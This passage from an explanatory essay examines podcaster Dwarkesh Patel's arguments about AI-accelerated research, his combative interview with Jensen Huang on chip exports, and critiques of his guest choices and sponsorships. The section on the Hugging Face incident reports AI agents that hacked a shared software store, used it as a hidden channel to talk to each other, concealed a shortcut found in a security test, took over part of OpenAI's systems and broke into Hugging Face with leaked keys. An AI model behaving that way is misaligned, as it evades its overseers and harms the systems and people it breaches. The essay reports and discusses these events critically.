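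He bases much of his case on mathematics. Two years earlier he had asked Amodei why models that know so much about so many fields don't connect ideas and make discoveries. A reader commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast site called a version of this puzzle the "Dwarkesh Dilemma". Patel thinks the models have now begun to do this in mathematics, and have produced hundreds of important results. Williams reports that a week after his essay, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in the field.

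Patel agrees with Toby Ord that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding profound new fields of mathematics, but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without being able to do either. He also thinks the weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians mostly want to understand, so a new concept can be worth more to them than a long list of settled conjectures. A lab wants a recipe that trains a smarter model or trains one more cheaply, and it can measure whether it has found one. Trying thousands of ideas could therefore work very well for machine learning, even though it may be a poor way to do mathematics.

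The last step in the argument is that progress on these measures spreads to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, for translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating text and images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems before applying them elsewhere. So Patel can accept the argument and still believe that current models are worse than people at almost everything. The models only have to become very good at AI research, and they will then build successors with the general abilities they lack, presumably including continual learning.

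He imagines them fitting as much progress into one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. OpenAI released those models about six years apart, so he is predicting roughly six times the average pace. METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. This supports his claim that the process has begun, but is far from showing that the pace will reach six times the average.

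Cindy Wu raised a harder objection on X. She argued that before an AI can improve on a metric, somebody has to define one that the AI can't game. Turning fuzzy goals into such metrics takes data and training environments, and Wu considers it most of the work of making AGI. In her reading, Patel skipped this work by assuming that AI would automate the data as well.

Patel replied on 24 November that good metrics already exist. In pretraining, researchers try to reduce the model's prediction error on text it hasn't seen. They could also measure how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or how quickly one trained only on pre-1700 texts could figure out general relativity. On data, he cited the pretraining study he had paid for, in which the public datasets improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic data. Machine-learning researchers can do that work without expertise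 in other fields.

His reply is convincing for pretraining, where the metric has existed for years. It is weaker for later training, where somebody has to define good video editing or good legal advice and stop the model from cheating. Patel argues that nobody needs a metric for editing if a better learning algorithm improves editing along with everything else. Wu would presumably answer that labs can't tell whether an algorithm is better in general until they have measured these hard-to-define skills too. Patel evidently considered the question open, because the Kokotajlo and Erdil episode, released three days later, ends with a chapter on whether AI research is verifiable.

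## What do critics say about his format, guests and independence, and how does he answer?

Cindy Wu objected to one step in one of Patel's arguments. Other critics object to how he runs the show and to the people he associates with.

### Is he too easy on powerful guests?

In 2024, TIME mentioned a complaint that podcasts like Patel's are too friendly to tech leaders and let them give meandering answers that a newspaper reporter would interrupt. As evidence, the article linked to a Bloomberg newsletter about Lex Fridman, another host of very long interviews, rather than about Patel. TIME followed the complaint with Patel's aim to make "the highest quality intellectual content out there", which doesn't answer it because either a gentle or a hard interview could meet that goal.

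Patel's April 2026 interview with Huang can be compared directly with Huang's other podcast interviews. According to ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh*, Huang had appeared on more than fifteen podcasts of an hour or longer since the United States began restricting chip exports to China in October 2022, and hardly any of the hosts really raised the subject. Fridman's one question about China was how it had built so many world-class companies. John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary who runs the think tank CSIS, joked about his own brain scan. The analyst Ben Thompson did ask about the controls, but let Huang know how much he agreed with him.

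In the *Jensen Huang* transcript, Patel told Huang that he didn't know whether selling chips to China was a good idea, and that he liked to play devil's advocate. He started from Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had just declined to release publicly because it was so good at finding security flaws. It had found thousands of serious ones, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, for 27 years. Patel asked whether it would threaten American security if China had the chips to train such a model and run millions of copies.

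Huang answered that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a fairly ordinary amount of computing power, and that China already had plenty of it. He said China makes 60 per cent of the world's mainstream chips and has half of the world's AI researchers. He thought it would be safest for American and Chinese researchers to talk and agree on what not to use AI for.

Patel replied that export controls keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China, and he cited estimates that it has about a tenth of America's computing power. He argued that American labs can therefore reach dangerous capabilities first and give companies time to patch their software. He added that a million AI hackers are much more dangerous than a thousand, so chips still matter after a model has been trained. Huang said China could use more of its weaker chips, because it has plenty of energy and empty, fully powered data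 centres. When Patel asked how many chips Huawei had shipped, Huang said "a ton" and then "millions."

Huang grew irritated as this went on. Patel quoted Amodei's comparison of chip sales to giving North Korea nuclear weapons and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. Huang called the comparison "lunacy". When Patel pointed out that selling Teslas and iPhones in China hadn't locked Chinese buyers into American products, Huang answered, "You're not talking to somebody who woke up a loser." He also called Patel's premises extreme and "childish". Patel offered to move on, but Huang said there was no need because he was enjoying it.

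Patel's best question came late, when he asked how two of Huang's claims could both be true: that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips were far better, and that China would do the same things without Nvidia. Huang said that people without a better choice take the only one they have. Patel insisted that better chips mean more computing power and so better models, and Huang said, "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" He thought the sales were worth it because they keep the world's developers working on American technology. When Patel asked him to set the benefits aside and acknowledge a potential downside, Huang described the downside of not selling.

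Patel didn't win every exchange. Earlier, Huang had assured him that no shortage in the chip supply chain lasts more than two or three years. Patel said that other guests tell him the opposite and that he lacked the technical knowledge to judge. Huang reminded him that he was talking to the expert, and Patel moved on to his next subject. At the end of the China argument, Huang said that better transistors account for only a roughly 75 per cent improvement between two generations of Nvidia chips, while overall performance rose fiftyfold. He meant that China could get a long way with older manufacturing. Patel could have replied that most of the gain comes from Nvidia's own designs, which is a reason not to sell them to China, but he didn't.

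Many people who follow AI policy were delighted with Patel's interview of Jensen Huang. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* collects their reactions. Alec Stapp singled out the exchange about China's share of computing power, in which Huang counted chips rather than the number of calculations they can perform. Stapp thought only an interviewer with some technical knowledge could have caught this. Alex Imas said it should have been everyone's first question during Huang's months of interviews. Mowshowitz praised Patel for pushing, though he found that parts of the argument went in circles. Patel defended this on air, thanking Huang for going in circles with him because he thought it helped bring out the crux.

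Mowshowitz also suspected that Patel mostly believed the arguments he made as devil's advocate. Mowshowitz is probably right, since Patel had already argued in writing for export controls. It would have been more candid for Patel to tell Huang that he mostly believed them, although ChinaTalk described the devil's advocate approach as far more interesting than Thompson's agreement.

Some people defended Huang, or at least thought his side deserved a better hearing. Big Technology suggested that his strongest argument was that exporting American chips makes the world's AI models more likely to reflect American values, but that he couldn't say so without annoying Beijing. Dean Ball, a policy writer who calls himself an accelerationist, was sorry that Huang mostly failed, because hardly anyone in AI policy can oppose export controls and still be taken seriously. Sriram Krishnan thought people's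 reactions depended on whether they expected the labs to reach AGI soon.

ChinaTalk judged that Patel won the argument with Huang on substance, but it doubted his choice of cyberattacks as an example, because defenders can isolate their networks and a lead may not last long. It argued that Washington should worry at least as much about selling China the tools to make its own chips. It also quoted an X user who thought the two men argue differently because they have led different lives, and that Huang's refusal to lose may be a better guide to action than a consistent argument.

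### Wonder and alarm over Hugging Face

Paoletta writes in Columbia Journalism Review that Patel explains AI with "wide-eyed wonder", and that he was less interested in the legal questions and public alarm over the Hugging Face attack than in the "technical minutiae".

The monologue that Paoletta describes is a video reading of Patel's essay *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (2026). Patel had spent three days with 38- and 91-page reports on the incident and wanted to tell the whole story in plain English. Paoletta is right about the essay's sense of wonder. Patel writes of three secret "civilizations" of agents, each rising from the ashes of the last. He compares the agent that posted the first message on the agents' message board to Philip of Macedon, and the agent that later took over from it to Alexander.

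But Patel is also alarmed in the essay, and he blames OpenAI. He calls AI training "kinda sloppy" and says that OpenAI sometimes gave its agents impossible tasks by accident. In early July, the company noticed that agents had hacked a shared software store. It closed the hole but didn't notice that the agents had been using the store to talk to each other. In a later security test, agents were supposed to find a secret code by exploiting one particular flaw. Some found a shortcut and then worked on hiding it, although the automated grader checked only the secret code and would have passed them anyway. Patel also points out that the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, covered the attack on Hugging Face but not the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's own systems, which he considers "an even more concerning incident".

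Three days after publishing the essay, Patel released *Ajeya Cotra* (2026), an interview with one of the three outside investigators, under the subtitle "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get." Two weeks later he spent about 21 minutes of his interview with OpenAI's Noam Brown on Hugging Face and alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. So he did treat the incident as a danger, but he approached it as a problem for researchers, and Paoletta's point about the legal questions still has some merit.

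Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, made almost the opposite complaint. In *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, Marcus (2026) reprints a post by Anil Seth, who studies consciousness. Seth objected to phrases such as "giddy with excitement" and to the idea that agents die, because in his view software has no feelings and was never alive. He feared this language would distract people from OpenAI's lax security, mislead them about why the agents acted as they did, and encourage calls for AI rights. Marcus also quotes a much drier account of the same events by Jared Kubin, an investor. Kubin wrote that the agents saved text files to a shared drive they had permission to write to, and got into Hugging Face with 14 working access keys that people had left in public code.

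Seth's first fear seems misplaced, since much of the essay is about OpenAI's carelessness. His second is harder to dismiss. Patel took some of his language from the agents, who wrote "OH MY GOD!" when they found the message board and called themselves a collective. Semafor's *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) explains why borrowing their language is so tempting. A model works by multiplying matrices but communicates in English, so the board looked eerily like people talking. The messages justify calling the agents' words excited but don't establish that anything felt excitement, and a reader of Patel's essay could easily miss the difference.

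### Who is missing

In American Affairs, Brown-Heidenreich observes that *The Scaling Era* includes nothing from Marcus, although he built a career on arguing that scaling will hit fundamental limits. It also has nothing from Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who considers large language models a dead end. "This is a community talking to itself," she writes. She says she has looked to Patel's interviews herself for how to think about AI, and she finds tremendous value in hearing this community talk, but she wants readers to know that they are entering a worldview.

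Most of the book's dissent comes from François Chollet, who created Keras, a widely used deep-learning library, and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. He questions whether current models are truly intelligent. The book also includes an economic sceptic, Cowen. Patel said in his 2025 question-and-answer episode that Cowen doesn't expect explosive growth because bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy will absorb the gains.

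Since the book, Patel has interviewed Sutton and Karpathy, and Sutton made much the same complaint about language models as LeCun. The missing people therefore matter less, because the interviews still include their arguments. But Brown-Heidenreich doesn't consider either man much of a sceptic. In her view, they only dispute whether AI will bring the singularity within years or merely become a trillion-dollar industry.

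She also defends Patel's selection of guests. They disagree about whether AGI is five years away or decades away, and about whether today's safety methods are good enough. If they were only producing hype, she would expect them to agree more. This is a fair point about their sincerity, but people can disagree widely about dates and still share the premise that AI will transform everything. Kokotajlo and Erdil did so in November, when they agreed that even the lower of their estimates warranted a serious plan.

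Marcus's criticism of the Hugging Face essay doesn't depend on his forecasts about scaling, which look weaker after a year in which AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem. To discuss the incident, Patel chose an investigator from METR and a researcher at OpenAI, who both work inside the field, while Marcus or Seth would have made him defend the word "civilization".

People without any technical role are even less likely to be interviewed. Brown-Heidenreich contrasts the book, which records people at the centre of power, with older oral histories that recorded steelworkers, coal miners and people who had been enslaved because official archives left them out. She also found no debate in the book about export controls or whether federal law should override state AI laws. Patel partly filled this gap six months after publication, when he argued with Huang.

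Patel doesn't seem to have answered the review. He says he chooses guests by whether he wants to spend one to two weeks on their work, a test that doesn't include balance. That is a reasonable way for a curious person to run a show, but it becomes a problem when listeners use the show as a survey of expert opinion.

### Friends and sponsors

Huang raised the question of independence himself. "Why are you so fixated on that AI model?" he asked. "That one company?" He was talking about Mythos and, presumably, Anthropic. He complained that export controls sacrifice the chip industry for the benefit of one company. Huang had his own sales to defend, but Patel was making an argument that Anthropic's chief executive also makes, and had quoted him. Two of the friends who supply Patel with ideas work at Anthropic. Patel's arguments about computing power should be judged on their merits, but it is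 easier to be tough on a supplier of the labs than on friends who work at them.

His interview with Aschenbrenner gives more cause for worry. Patel called him "my friend" in the Dwarkesh Podcast's episode description and, according to the transcript, said on air that Aschenbrenner was probably the most significant of the three people who had taught him about AI. Aschenbrenner was starting an investment firm at the time, which later became the $1.5 billion hedge fund that Fortune (2025) profiled.

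Fortune attributes the rise of Patel's friend to investors eager to bet on AI, excitement about AGI and rivalry with China, so one podcast doesn't explain the friend's fund. Still, Patel did little to challenge his predicted date for AGI, though the friend had something to sell. Patel told listeners about the friendship so they can allow for it, but a stranger might have asked questions that he didn't.

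AI companies also sponsor the show. In September 2026, Patel listed Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's company xAI, among the sponsors of his interview with Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, one of xAI's main rivals. xAI was also supplying one of his video-production tools at the time, and Musk had been a guest that February.

Sponsors of the Huang episode included Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, and Crusoe, a cloud company whose business depends on renting out Nvidia's chips. Sponsorship evidently didn't stop Patel from pressing Huang, since the interview was the most combative one described here. Any effect it has on which companies he investigates, or which subjects he never takes up, would be much harder to see.

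In *American Affairs*, Brown-Heidenreich points out that no AI lab has ever employed Patel and says this frees him from financial conflicts of interest. That overstates his independence, since an AI company buys advertising on his show. He is still more independent than some of the hosts Paoletta groups him with. OpenAI bought the technology show *TBPN* in spring 2026 for more than $100 million, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has committed billions of dollars to AI start-ups, produces *The a16z Show*.

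Patel names his sponsors at the top of his episode pages and often tells listeners when a guest is a friend. He is less forthcoming about his own investments. Mowshowitz began his commentary on the Huang interview by disclosing that he owns Nvidia shares, but Patel doesn't say in his notes for the episode whether he owns any. He also doesn't seem to have explained publicly how he handles an interview when a competitor of the guest's company is paying for the advertisements.
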